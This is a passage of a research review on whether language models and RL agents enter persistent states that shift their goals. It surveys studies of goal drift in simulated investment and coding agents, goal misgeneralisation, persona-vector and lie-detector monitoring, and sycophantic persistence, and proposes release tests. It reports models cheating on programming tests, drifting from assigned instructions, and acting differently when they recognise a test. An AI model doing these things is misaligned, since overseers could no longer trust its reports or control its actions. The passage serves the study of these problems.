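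He also tried loops that discard all earlier text and keep only the newest output. Inserted text redirected these loops nearly every time, but only because it replaced everything the model would read next. When the software showed the model the inserted text once without storing it, 12 to 32 per cent of runs switched. Much of the apparent weakness therefore came from the software's rule for updating the context.

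### Conversations between models

Two copies of the same model in conversation form a loop of this kind, with no person to change the subject. In May 2025 Anthropic described a "spiritual bliss" attractor in Claude Opus 4. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, more than 90 per cent of the model's conversations with itself moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude, and then towards symbols and very few words.

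One proposed explanation is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of what it has just read, and neither corrects the other because both have the same bias. If every reply were 10 per cent more effusive than the last, the thirtieth would be about 17 times as effusive as the opening message. A partner that cut the effusiveness by 20 per cent at each of its turns would make it fade instead.

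In informal experiments posted online in early 2026, two copies of the same model talked to each other for 30 turns after an opening that let them discuss anything. GPT-5.2 drifted into designing systems and procedures, and did much the same when the opening asked it to talk about climbing. When told not to do this, it began normally but had returned to elaborate decision procedures by turn 22. Saved copies of Olmo 3 from late in supervised fine-tuning repeated whole paragraphs, while those from after preference training moved on to more varied subjects. Karouzos and colleagues found that preference training reduced the variety among Olmo's separate answers, so a model's separate answers can become more alike even as it repeats itself less within a conversation.

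In *Attractor States*, a more controlled study from June 2026, Ko and Geiping had seven models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with copies of themselves and with one another, and converted each reply into an embedding. Conversations between copies of a model started in similar parts of the embedding space and ended in regions typical of that model. The same regions reappeared when the debaters had no assigned side and when the researchers repeated some of the debates.

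Their main measure of how separate these regions are is weak evidence. It divides the average squared distance between two models' endpoints by the spread of one model's own endpoints, and they treat a value above 1 as separation. That distance includes the spread of both models, so the value can never fall below 1. Two models with the same distribution of endpoints would score 2, and half of the reported scores are lower than that. The repeated debates are better evidence that each model has a typical destination, though not of clear gaps between destinations.

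When different models debated each other, their endpoints were on average 23.6 per cent closer together than when each debated itself. Ko and Geiping measured how far each model moved towards its partner, on a scale from 0 (it ended where it would have ended alone) to 1 (it ended where its partner would have). Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67. Haiku also often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do the same. But models also moved in directions other than towards their partners, so the result was not simply a compromise between two styles.

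### Narrower answers and changed priorities

The five conditions separate these cases more clearly than the word "collapse" does:

| Case | Internal | Broad | Distinct | Persistent | Changes what the model pursues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost variety | Yes, in the weights | Yes | No, a matter of degree | Yes, until retraining | Not shown |
| Lost entropy | Yes, in the weights | Yes, most on trained tasks | Usually a matter of degree | Yes, until retraining | Not by itself |
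| Collapsed router | Yes, in the weights | Untested | Yes, in the equation | Self-sustaining during training | No |
| Reasoning loop | Yes, through the text | Untested | Probably | Self-sustaining through the text | Not shown |
| Disturbed recursive loop | Yes, through the text | Untested | Unclear | Mostly while the insertion remains | Not measured |
| Settled conversation | Yes, through the text | Style, subject, sometimes opinion | Unclear | Probably, through the text | Possibly |

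Typicality bias can narrow a model's output without changing its priorities. Raising three probabilities to the seventh power, for example, leaves them in the same order. Doya attributed the same effect to noradrenaline, with an agent picking its favourite option more consistently but keeping the same favourite. An effective objective is a ranking, and typicality bias doesn't change how the model ranks equally good answers.

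Reinforcement learning can change the ranking, as it did in the models that learned to cheat on programming tests, but the reward caused that change. A model could learn the same cheating while keeping high entropy, or lose entropy while learning to solve problems honestly.

A model caught in a loop while working on a proof has stopped making progress, but it may still rank a finished proof above another repetition. An experimenter could test this by interrupting the loop and offering the model a choice between the two. If it chose the proof, the loop would be more like the loss of an ability than the adoption of a new goal.

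The debates come closest to showing a change in what a model pursues. Some GPT debaters that Ko and Geiping had assigned to oppose a proposal became more supportive of it, while Grok remained strongly supportive. But the models reported these opinions in a questionnaire, and Mythos 5's answers about its attack were poor evidence of what it did. It is similarly unclear whether copies of Claude whose conversations end in gratitude prefer such conversations or were led there by small habits of style. Offering them another task at the start and again at turn 30 would help distinguish these explanations.

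## Reinforcement learning agents and agents on long tasks

In a standard language model, a changed condition persists through text, through stored activations that the text can recreate, or through altered weights. A recurrent agent can also do what the mouse's hypothalamus does and keep a state going through its own activity. The smallest example is a single unit whose next value depends on its last one:

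$$h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + o_t)$$

Without input, this unit stays at either +0.96 or −0.96, the same two stable points as in the toy switch for roaming and dwelling worms. If it is at −0.96 and receives an input of 2 for one step, it jumps to about +0.08, then climbs to +0.96 over the next seven steps without further input. An input of 1.5 is too weak to switch it, and the unit returns to −0.96. After a successful switch, the unit's value is the only trace of the input, so an experimenter cannot undo the switch by deleting a record.

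This makes recurrent agents the closest artificial match to a brain, although they normally lack slow chemistry like the mouse's neuropeptides. Larger networks can learn several stable states, and the training method affects which ones. In *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (2025), networks that learned from reward often settled into oscillations, especially when the stimulus was ambiguous, while networks trained on the correct answers mostly settled at fixed points.

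*A neural-astrocyte architecture implements a hybrid automaton for evidence accumulation* (2026) describes a recurrent model that moves between attractors when it switches rules. While an action keeps earning a reward, the model's activity circles in one attractor. The loss of the reward drives the activity to another attractor, but both rules serve the same purpose of earning rewards.

### One network with opposite behaviours

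Biological neuromodulators can change many connections at once. In *Neuromodulators generate multiple context-relevant behaviors in a recurrent neural network*, Tsuda, Pate and colleagues simplified this to multiplying a network's weights by a single number. They trained networks on a version of the Go/No-Go task, in which a network has to respond to a stimulus or hold back. Each network had to answer the same positive signal with an output of +1 (go) when its weights were normal and 0 (no go) when every weight was halved.

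Ten independently trained networks learned both behaviours. Rescaling a tenth of the neurons was enough to produce both, and networks with nine separately modulated groups learned nine sets of responses. Changing a single scaling factor can have such a large effect on behaviour because, as in the toy switch, weaker feedback can remove stable points.

Tsuda and colleagues also found that, for the same stimulus, the activity of the whole network followed one repeatable path with modulation and a separate one without it. They call these paths hypertubes. They trained 29 networks with full modulation, a factor of 9, and tested them at intermediate factors. The activity shifted smoothly from one path to the other, and the output passed through intermediate values. The output was halfway at a factor of 2.1 in the most sensitive network and 6.5 in the least sensitive. The steepness of the change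 varied even more, from 0.9 to 26.3, so the change was almost abrupt in some networks and gradual in others, although all had learned the same two behaviours.

An intermediate factor produces a steady intermediate condition, so the separate paths are not modes. The same property let the networks imitate graded hunger. Tsuda and colleagues trained them to match how readily flies respond to sugar when fed and when starved for two days, using factors of 1 and 5. At a factor of 3, which was not used in training, the networks responded much like flies starved for one day.

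In all these experiments the experimenter set the factor, and the network's activity could not maintain it. Training also taught the network both behaviours directly. The model shows that one chemical signal could make a fixed circuit behave very differently, but for the state to sustain itself, the network would have to control its own factor, as the worm's NSM neurons help to control their own inhibition.

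### What trained agents pursue

Most evidence about the goals of reinforcement learning agents comes from their behaviour in unfamiliar surroundings. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) retells a well-known example in which an agent received a reward for collecting a coin in a video game. During training, going to the end of the level usually meant reaching the coin, and the agent learned to go to the end of the level instead of looking for the coin. Papers published in 2022 named this problem goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues something its designers did not intend.

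Moving the coin reveals a goal that was already in the agent's weights, without changing the agent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why ordinary training can miss the problem. Suppose one of 1,000 training levels has the coin in an unusual place, and an agent that ignores the coin scores 0 there and 1 everywhere else. Its average score is 0.999, so training for a high average hardly penalises the wrong goal. But its regret, the gap between its score and the best possible one, is 1 in the unusual level. Training that minimises the worst regret would therefore correct the wrong goal. In the paper's experiments, regret-based methods were more robust, though not perfect.

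Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured such goals with pairwise choices. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, most of them in two stages with a different object in each. They then put every agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, testing 276 pairs of objects in 100 mazes each. One score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the pairs left out of the fit. The agents' effective objectives were thus fairly coherent, even for objects they had never seen.

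The agent also kept its values from the first stage through the second, even for features that no longer earned a reward. For example, if both objects were crosses, the agent came to value crosses more and learned less about the new colour. This is a persistent goal, but it is stored in the agent's weights.

### Plans held in activity

Researchers have studied what information recurrent activity holds in agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict from an agent's hidden state which way it would later walk or push a box at each square. Together, these predictions formed a plan for the whole board, which the agent extended and revised as it went.

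They then edited the plan in 400 levels designed to offer a short and a long route. In 200 the agent could walk either route, and in the other 200 it could push a box along either. Normally it chose the short route. When they added the probe's vectors to the last layer, it walked the long route in 98.8 per cent of cases and pushed the box the long way in 80.6 per cent. With random vectors of similar size, it did so in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent. The agent was still trying to get the boxes onto the targets, so the edit changed its plan but not its goal. The experimenters repeated part of the edit at every step, so the result does not show that the new plan would have lasted without this repetition.

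In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence that the activity carries a plan forward. They found 59 channels of the hidden state that store future moves. Erasing what these channels held from the previous step, while letting the network recompute them from its current view, cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent.

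The plans also compete. When two routes were equally good, both were active at first, but the slightly stronger one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections between them, both stayed active. An agent can evidently learn to select one of two distinct plans through mutual inhibition, which also keeps roaming and dwelling separate in worms. Taufeeque and colleagues also argue that the agent has learned an objective of its own, because the same activity helps it evaluate routes, but that objective stays the same whichever route the agent selects.

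No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to show a self-sustaining flip of goals in a recurrent agent. To show one, researchers would have to push the hidden state once, stop, and find that the agent ranked outcomes differently for the rest of the episode. Researchers have separately found stable activity, competition between plans, and hidden states they can edit, but nobody has yet shown that an agent's goals can flip and stay flipped in this way.

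### How a language model keeps hold of a task

Language model agents also represent what they are about to do. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that probes could recover a rough map, the goal's location and multi-step plans from a model navigating a grid. But a transformer can't hold a goal the way the Sokoban agent holds a plan, because passing a signal from one token to the next uses up a layer.

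In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in a 64-layer coding model. They gave it lists of two to four small programming tasks and found attention heads whose output encoded the next task before the model began writing it. Transplanting this output into the model's processing of a program in another language usually made it carry out the same task. The encoding became readable only around layer 40, with 24 layers remaining, yet it often lasted well beyond 30 tokens.

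Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model repeatedly rereads the task and compares it with the work done so far. To test this, they took 250 of the attention heads thought to do this and replaced the keys and values they read from the task description with those from a different list. The model switched to the other list's next task about 94 per cent of the time. Changing the heads' queries to reflect a different set of finished tasks worked 57 per cent of the time, against 3 per cent with random heads. The second result leaves part of the mechanism unexplained, and the goals tested were short tasks written in the prompt rather than the model's own preferences. Still, if longer tasks work similarly, the stability of an agent's goal depends on how reliably it rereads that goal as its context grows.

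### Drift from an assigned goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this stability by having four models run a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, and the available stocks forced a choice between the two. The drift score is the share of money that went to stocks fitting the assigned goal in an undisturbed run, minus the share in the test. A fall from 80 to 60 per cent gives a score of 0.2.

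Agents told either to seek profit or to cut emissions received news reports and emails that favored the other goal over 30 simulated quarters. When the prompt simply stated the goal, drift scores reached 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit-seeking agents and 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions-cutting agents. A more forceful prompt greatly reduced the drift. In a harder test, agents had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, though it sometimes failed to sell a few old ones.

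Newer models resisted the emails and news almost completely. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found that, of the models they tested, only GPT-4o mini showed lasting drift over 30 steps. They then had the other models take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued its drift over the next ten steps, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a simulated emergency room, where agents ranked patients, most models recovered after such a takeover, so a transcript's influence depends on the task as well as the model.

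*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on more realistic work, a series of 12 programming requests in random order. A standing instruction favoured one value, such as speed, while comments in the code favoured another, such as security. GPT-5 mini at first followed an instruction to skip a security check for speed, but by the ninth request it broke the instruction in all ten runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke the same instruction. When the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured speed, there was little drift.

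### Forgetting, copying and changing goals

An agent that has forgotten its instructions can look just like one that has changed its objective. Arike and colleagues tested for forgetting by replacing the temporary profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length, which kept the instructions just as far back in the context. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance alone was not the main cause.

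One test of copying kept the user's messages from that phase and replaced the agent's replies with random strings. The more of these replies the context contained, the worse the agents later did at their assigned goal. Models that had drifted more in the original experiment tended to decline more, but most of these correlations were not statistically significant. An agent that copies random strings may simply fail to trade, which is different from trading for the wrong goal.

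Menon and colleagues' reversal test separates copying from forgetting more clearly. An agent pursued profit for 15 steps, then the experimenters rewrote the system prompt to ask for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually kept pursuing profit, although the prompt no longer told them to. Their earlier actions could have caused this, but the news and emails in the second phase also contained arguments for profit, so the test doesn't show that those actions were enough on their own. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, as did Sonnet 4.5 when it reasoned before acting.

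Almost every run followed only one of the two goals. The prompt told agents to put their whole budget into the assigned goal, which would produce this pattern even if the agents didn't have two distinct modes.

Copying explains GPT-5 mini's behaviour in the programming tasks less well. Its early replies all obeyed the instruction, so copying them should have kept it obedient. A more likely cause is the accumulating comments, together with a preference for security learned in training. In that case, its ranking of security and speed may never have changed, and the instruction may only have had less influence on its behaviour. Saebo and colleagues did not test whether deleting the comments would make the agent obey again.

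Some apparent drift is only poor execution. After their goal changed, several models tested by Menon and colleagues named the new goal correctly and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell old holdings. GPT-5 mini did much better when the prompt explicitly counted existing holdings as part of the budget. Saebo and colleagues similarly suspect that some of the violations that occurred without hostile comments were failures of ability. On long tasks, a test for a changed objective also has to remove the agent's old replies and the arguments against its instructions from the context.

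### An agent with a built-in mood

Researchers can also give an agent a persistent state and observe what it does. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, published in January 2026, added a simple emotional state to a language model with seven billion parameters. The state consisted of three numbers, for how positive, how aroused and how dominant the agent should be. After each turn, a word-based sentiment tool estimated these from the conversation, the software updated the state, and a description of it went into the next prompt. The update had two parts:

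$$u_{t+1} = \mu u_t + (1-\mu)(\hat{a}_t - a_t), \qquad a_{t+1} = a_t + u_{t+1}$$

Here $a_t$ is the stored state, $\hat{a}_t$ is the latest estimate, and $u_t$ is how fast the state is changing. The inertia $\mu$ sets how much of that speed carries over to the next turn. If the estimate drops from 0 to −1 and stays there, the state follows in one turn with $\mu = 0$. After four turns, the state has overshot to −1.18 with $\mu = 0.8$, and has only reached −0.44 with $\mu = 0.95$.

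Each agent went through the same 25-turn conversation five times. The user became hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. The hysteresis in positivity grew with inertia, but recovery did not follow the same order:

| Agent | Hysteresis | Runs in which positivity recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No stored state | 0 | 0 of 5 |
| Stored state, no inertia | 4.36 | 5 of 5 |
| Inertia 0.8 | 6.85 | 5 of 5 |
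| Inertia 0.95 | 21.19 | 0 of 5 |

Two agents never recovered. The one without a stored state showed positivity near zero throughout, so there was no clear fall to recover from. The one with the highest inertia was still in a negative mood at the end, 11 turns after the user had begun to make peace.

In this experiment, the persistence was built in by software that stored the state outside the model. The agent in the first row had no stored state that could lag, so its zero follows from the design. The experiment therefore shows what such a state would do to an agent, but not that language models have one. Like simple smoothing, inertia adds lag without creating a second stable mood. The study measured emotional tone and did not offer the agent choices, so it is unknown whether the lingering bad mood would have changed what the agent pursued.

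## How to detect a persistent state

If an agent has a stored emotional state, its mood can be read directly from its software as three numbers. Most models keep no such record, so researchers have to infer a state, as neuroscientists do with animals. Neuroscientists divide behaviour into periods, read states from neural activity, and disturb the brain to see how long the effect lasts. All three methods have counterparts for language models, and all can produce false positives.

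### Dividing behaviour into states

Trained mice can get 10 to 20 per cent of trials wrong even when the right answer is easy to see. Researchers had usually assumed that these lapses occur at random from trial to trial. In *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022) asked whether the lapses come in runs instead. They analysed 37 mice that turned a wheel to show whether a striped pattern was on the left or right of a screen, earning a drop of water for each correct turn.

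They fitted a hidden Markov model, the method that also separated roaming from dwelling in worms. Here each hidden state is a rule for choosing. In state $k$, the probability of a rightward turn on trial $t$ is

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w_k \cdot x_t}}.$$

The vector $x_t$ holds the pattern's contrast and side, a constant, the mouse's previous choice and the previous pattern's side. The weights $w_k$ set how much each of these counts in state $k$. Another set of probabilities describes how likely the mouse is to stay in a state or move to another after each trial. The fitting software estimates the weights and probabilities from the choices alone, with no record of when the mouse switched states.

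Three states described the mice well: an engaged state, in which the mouse followed the pattern, and two biased states, in which it mostly turned left or mostly turned right. One mouse was correct on 80 per cent of trials overall, but on 90 per cent in the engaged state and only 60 and 58 per cent in the biased ones. If the probability of staying in a state from one trial to the next is $p$, the average stay is $1/(1-p)$ trials. The median of this average across mice was 24 trials for the engaged state and 12 or 13 for the biased ones. If lapses occurred at random on a fifth of trials, they would come in runs averaging only 1.25 trials.

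The model also predicted choices that Ashwood and colleagues had left out of the fit. Its accuracy was 4.2 per cent higher than that of a single-rule model, which predicted 78 per cent of choices, and 2.8 per cent higher than that of the random-lapse model. These small gains add up over many trials. For the mouse above, the advantage over the single-rule model was 0.13 bits per trial, which made the mouse's choices in 900 test trials about $10^{35}$ times more probable under this model than under the single-rule model. A graph of average choices against contrast would not have shown the difference, because random lapses and long biased stretches can produce the same curve.

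### States, or slices of a drift

A hidden Markov model finds states in any data because it can represent a change only as a switch between states. If a mouse's attention fades steadily over 100 trials, a two-state model will probably assign the first half to an engaged state and the second half to a disengaged one.

Ashwood and colleagues addressed this objection by fitting a rival model, PsyTrack, in which the same weights drift a little from trial to trial. The three-state model predicted the left-out choices better than PsyTrack for all 37 mice. When they fitted both models to choices simulated with drifting weights, the two did about equally well, so the comparison does not automatically favour discrete states. This is a good reply, though it covers only the kinds of drift they simulated. The number of states is less certain, because four or five predicted slightly better than three,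 and they chose three partly for simplicity.

Measurements the model never used provide another check. In every mouse, response times differed between the engaged and biased states. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* links similar performance states to how alert mice are and how much they move. In *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making*, Mohammadi, Ashwood and Pillow (2025) let the chance of a switch depend on recent events and found that mice were more likely to disengage after earning more rewards. They suggest the mice had drunk enough. If so, the switch reflects a change in what the mouse wants. The choices alone could not have shown this, because a tired mouse would also ignore the pattern.

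For a language model, a turn of conversation can serve as a trial. *Multimodal Hidden Markov Models for Persistent Emotional State Tracking* (2026) uses turns this way to track the emotions expressed in consultations, with the number of states fixed in advance. The closest work on language models themselves is by Simhi and colleagues, but they labelled each reply from its wording, so their states are visible behaviours. Because their method needs no activations, they could also apply it to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, where carryover from one answer to the next ranged from none to moderate.

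To look for a changed objective, an experimenter could offer an agent a choice at every turn, such as a faster program or a safer one, and estimate how much weight the agent gives to speed and safety in each state. This would take a lot of data. If an agent has a 96 per cent chance of staying in its state after each turn, 46 per cent of 20-turn conversations will contain no switch.

### Reading a trait from activations

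Nair and colleagues found the mouse's aggressive state in the joint activity of many neurons. Persona vectors apply a similar idea to character traits. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), which summarises research by Chen and colleagues, describes an automated procedure that needs only the name of a trait and a description of it:

1. Software generates prompts that bring out the trait, such as evil, and prompts that bring out its opposite.
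2. The model under study answers them.
3. The researchers subtract its average activations over the answers that lack the trait from the average over those that show it. The difference is the persona vector, $v$.
4. They steer the model with $v$ and check that the trait appears.

The projection $h \cdot v$ then gives a running measure of the trait. Chen and colleagues tested this on Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, mainly with three traits, which were evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. They gave the models system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, and measured the projection before the reply began. A high projection predicted a reply that showed the trait.

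The vectors can also track and predict the effects of training. After fine-tuning, a model's shift along a vector correlated strongly with the change in its behaviour. Comparing how far the training answers and the model's own answers lay along the vector gave an estimate of that change before training. In a collection of a million real conversations, this method picked out examples that would make a model more sycophantic, including some that another language model had judged harmless. Training on the highest-scoring examples produced the most sycophancy.

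*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* found that persona vectors had three to ten times the effect of random vectors and of vectors built from shuffled labels, all applied at the same strength. The effects of the random and shuffled-label vectors stayed near zero, which suggests that pushing a model in just any direction isn't enough to make it behave oddly.

A signal that correlates strongly with a shifted state can still produce mostly false alarms, because shifted conversations may be rare. For example, a monitor might catch 90 per cent of shifted conversations and wrongly flag 5 per cent of normal ones. If one conversation in 1,000 has shifted, then out of 100,000 the monitor will correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 4,995, so fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms will be real.

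A single reading also can't show whether a state persists. *Persona vectors*, the researchers' own short account of their work, suggests that personas persist for many tokens, but only as a conjecture about why the method works. Beckmann and Butlin found that a model's position on the Assistant Axis follows the user during the user's turn, so readings taken at different points in a conversation may not be comparable. A fair test would take readings before the trigger, during it and after its removal, always at the same point in the model's reply, such as the first token.

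### What else a probe may be reading

The system prompts in the monitoring experiment gave the model different instructions, so a vector could have passed by detecting those instructions. Probes that detect lies have the same weakness. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) uses 8,916 answers from three models. Half came from the ordinary assistant, and half from characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther. A probe could separate the two halves by detecting the system prompt alone. The researchers therefore put true and false answers under the same character's prompt, and many of the eight probes they tested then failed.

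They also built three sets of examples in which truth conflicted with some other property. In one, the model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The wrong answer, 11, was in square brackets, and the right answer, 13, was in round ones. Probes that tracked obedience instead of truth labelled the wrong answers true and the right ones false. All eight probes failed at least one of the three tests, but a new linear probe passed them all after training on examples that separated truth from some of these other properties. The failures therefore seem to come more from the training examples than from the use of linear probes.

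The same remedy would work for a persona vector that may be responding to a topic. An "evil" vector should give a high reading for cruel advice about gardening and a low one for a kind letter to a murder victim's family. Researchers should also compare the probe with a classifier that uses only the text. *Structured but Silent* (2026) did this with 220 questions worded to mislead, using probes that predicted which abilities each question required. The probes were right on all three scales 60 per cent of the time, against 36 to 39 per cent for the text classifiers.

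A probe that detects the right property may still not be detecting a lasting state. Simhi and colleagues measured the angle between a model's average activations when it refused and when it did not, and likewise for other behaviours. Behaviours with larger angles carried over more from turn to turn, with a correlation of 0.78. But shuffling the topics removed most of the carryover and left the angles about the same. Activations can evidently differ clearly between two conditions without making the model stay in either one.

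### Regimes in activation dynamics

In *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (January 2026), Ugail and Howard tried to distinguish a model's states by how its activations change over time, much as researchers distinguish waking from anaesthesia in brain recordings. They recorded 128 activation values at each of 256 tokens in GPT-2-medium, a small model from 2019. Their index combines measurements of how long fluctuations tend to continue in the same direction and how much the synchrony between the 128 values varies.

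The comparison covered five conditions with 15 runs each. The index averaged 0.41 when the prompts called for reasoning, −0.58 when they called for repeating a word or phrase, and −0.19 when the model chose its tokens very randomly. In two damaged versions of the model, it averaged 0.17 and 0.19. Of the four comparisons with reasoning, only the one with random sampling remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

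The published statistics are inconsistent. The test for any difference among the five conditions gave an F value of 3.75, but the averages and standard errors in the paper's table imply about 23. The reported t value for the comparison between reasoning and repetition is 2.48, but the same table implies about 7.9. The differences may therefore be clearer than the paper states, but checking this would require the original data.

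A more basic problem is that the index may reflect the text instead of a state. Repetitive text will produce repetitive activations in almost any model. The damage was in layers 20 to 23, while the recordings came from blocks 1, 4, 7 and 10. In a transformer, later layers can affect earlier ones only through the tokens the model writes, so any effect of the damage on the index must have come through the text. Ugail and Howard acknowledge that changed text could explain such effects. They also describe the overlap between conditions as continuous variation, not discrete states. Because they never removed a condition partway through a run, the experiment provides no evidence that a state persisted.

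### Partial release tests

Vinograd and colleagues stimulated a few neurons in the mouse hypothalamus, then stopped, and showed that the hypothalamus can sustain activity by itself. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) applies a similar test to language models. Steering only briefly at the start, often at a single token, produced much of the effect of steering throughout. The brief steering even influenced the format of final answers that came after a stretch of reasoning. The paper leaves open how much of this came from the altered activations and how much from the text the model had already written.

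Liu separated the effect of the text already written from that of a state held inside the model, in a simpler case. A model steered into a new language usually continued in it after the steering stopped. Liu then gave the unsteered model an opening already written in that language, and the model continued in that language on 11 of 12 prompts, compared with none of 12 after an ordinary opening. The text alone was enough to produce the effect, so explaining it didn't require a neuron that held the state.

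The most complete release test so far, in *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026), concerns facts. A simulated user insisted more and more strongly on a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, then asked the model to ignore the earlier pressure. Seven open models each answered 500 questions from two collections. For one model on one collection, the probability of the wrong answer was 9 per cent without pressure, 93 per cent under pressure and still 73 per cent after the request to ignore it.

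That request restored normal answers in only two of the 14 pairs, and so did the user admitting the mistake. Deleting the conversation worked in all 14, as expected, because the model then received nearly the same input as before the pressure. A neutral conversation of similar length did not cause the error, so length alone does not explain it. But the deleted text contained both the user's claims and the model's own answers, and Shnaidman points out that the experiment cannot show which of them sustained the error. The experiment also did not test whether the effect faded with time or changed the model's preferences.

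### A full release test

A full test for a changed objective would combine the strengths of these experiments:

1. Measure the agent's preferences with a fixed set of choices, such as whether to report a failing test or delete it.
2. Induce the shift over about ten turns, and measure again to confirm that it happened.
3. Remove the trigger.
4. Insert neutral turns, with user messages written in advance and identical in every run.
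5. Repeat the measurement after 0, 1, 5, 20 and 50 neutral turns.

The experimenter should take each measurement on a copy of the conversation and then discard the copy, so that the questions do not become part of the agent's history. *ContextEcho* uses this method in coding sessions. The measurement should also be based on the agent's choices, because its descriptions of itself can mislead. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models playing characters with marked ADHD symptoms kept describing themselves the same way throughout a conversation, while observers saw the symptoms fade. A reading from the preference vector could supplement the choices but not replace them.

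The trigger could be an instruction, a persuasive user or a period of steering. It could also be a single edit to the stored keys and values after the model has read the prompt, which adds no text to the context. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) uses this method. Activation capping would not work as a trigger because it is designed to prevent a shift.

After the trigger's removal, the experimenter continues the conversation in four ways:

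- **Continued run.** The model keeps the activations it stored during the shift. If the trigger was text, the experimenter deletes the trigger's own entries from the cache and keeps the later ones.
- **Fresh run.** The same model starts again from the remaining transcript and rebuilds its cache.
- **Rewritten replies.** The same model starts from a transcript in which someone has rewritten its shifted replies in its normal manner, with the same facts and about the same length.
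- **Another model.** A different model, which never met the trigger, continues the transcript used in the fresh run.

A control group goes through an ordinary conversation of the same length without a trigger, and the other model needs a control group of its own. The hypotheses then make different predictions:

| What keeps the shift going | Continued run | Fresh run | Rewritten replies | Another model |
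|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, once the trigger has gone | Normal | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| Stored activations, beyond what the text can restore | Shifted | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| The shifted replies, for any model that reads them | Shifted | Shifted | Normal | Shifted |
| The shifted replies, but only in this model | Shifted | Shifted | Normal | Normal |
| The user's messages or the results of tools | Shifted | Shifted | Shifted | Probably shifted |

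Real results may fall between these rows. If 15 per cent of choices are bad in the continued run, 10 per cent in the fresh run and 5 per cent in the control group, the text and the stored activations probably both contribute. If the shift persists in the fresh run, the experimenter can then remove the old replies one by one as the model writes new ones, to test whether the shift sustains itself.

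Rewriting is the hardest part to do well. In an agent's session, the new replies also have to match the tool results, because a reply about keeping a file makes no sense if the log below it shows the file being deleted. The control conversation also needs care. *ContextEcho* compared real coding sessions with meaningless filler and found that unrelated or shuffled real sessions changed the models' manner about as much as the original session did. Using filler as the control would therefore make an ordinary long conversation look like a trigger.

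The experimenter should save everything the software sends to the model and everything the model returns. Fraile Navarro found the cause of Paul's lost identity in the software's source code, then confirmed it by logging the requests sent to the model. The delivery software in that case would have discarded nine of 37 abnormal replies before the user saw them and removed the most revealing token from 19 others.

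### How many runs

Small differences in the rate of bad choices take many runs to detect. For two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number needed in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 5 and 15 per cent, the formula gives 137 runs per group, and a slightly more exact version gives 140. The four ways of continuing and one control group would take about 700 runs, plus 140 for the second model's control group. Distinguishing a rate of 5 per cent from one of 10 per cent would take about 435 runs per group.

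Asking more questions in each run helps less than it seems to. If ten answers from one conversation correlate at 0.5, they carry about as much information as two independent answers. A small remaining shift can also go unnoticed when a result looks "normal", because seven bad choices in 140 runs, for example, are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 10 per cent.

### If the model recognises the test

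A model that gets a strange instruction, then 20 bland requests and a moral dilemma, may suspect it is being tested. It may then behave well from that point on, which would look like recovery, or keep acting the way it thinks the experimenter wants, which would look like persistence. The newer Claude models in Järviniemi and colleagues' replays often recognised that they were in a test.

A test is harder for an agent to recognise when it is built from real work. *ContextEcho* uses 57 real sessions that people donated, but its questions begin by asking the model to "set the coding task aside for a moment", which signals a change of subject. It would be better to make the choice being tested part of the job, for example by letting the agent come across a failing test while fixing a bug.

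The experimenter can also ask the model, in a separate copy that is then discarded, whether it thinks the conversation is a test. If suspicion is equally common in the triggered and control groups but the rates of bad choices differ, suspicion alone is unlikely to explain the difference. This check is imperfect because a model may suspect a test without reporting it.

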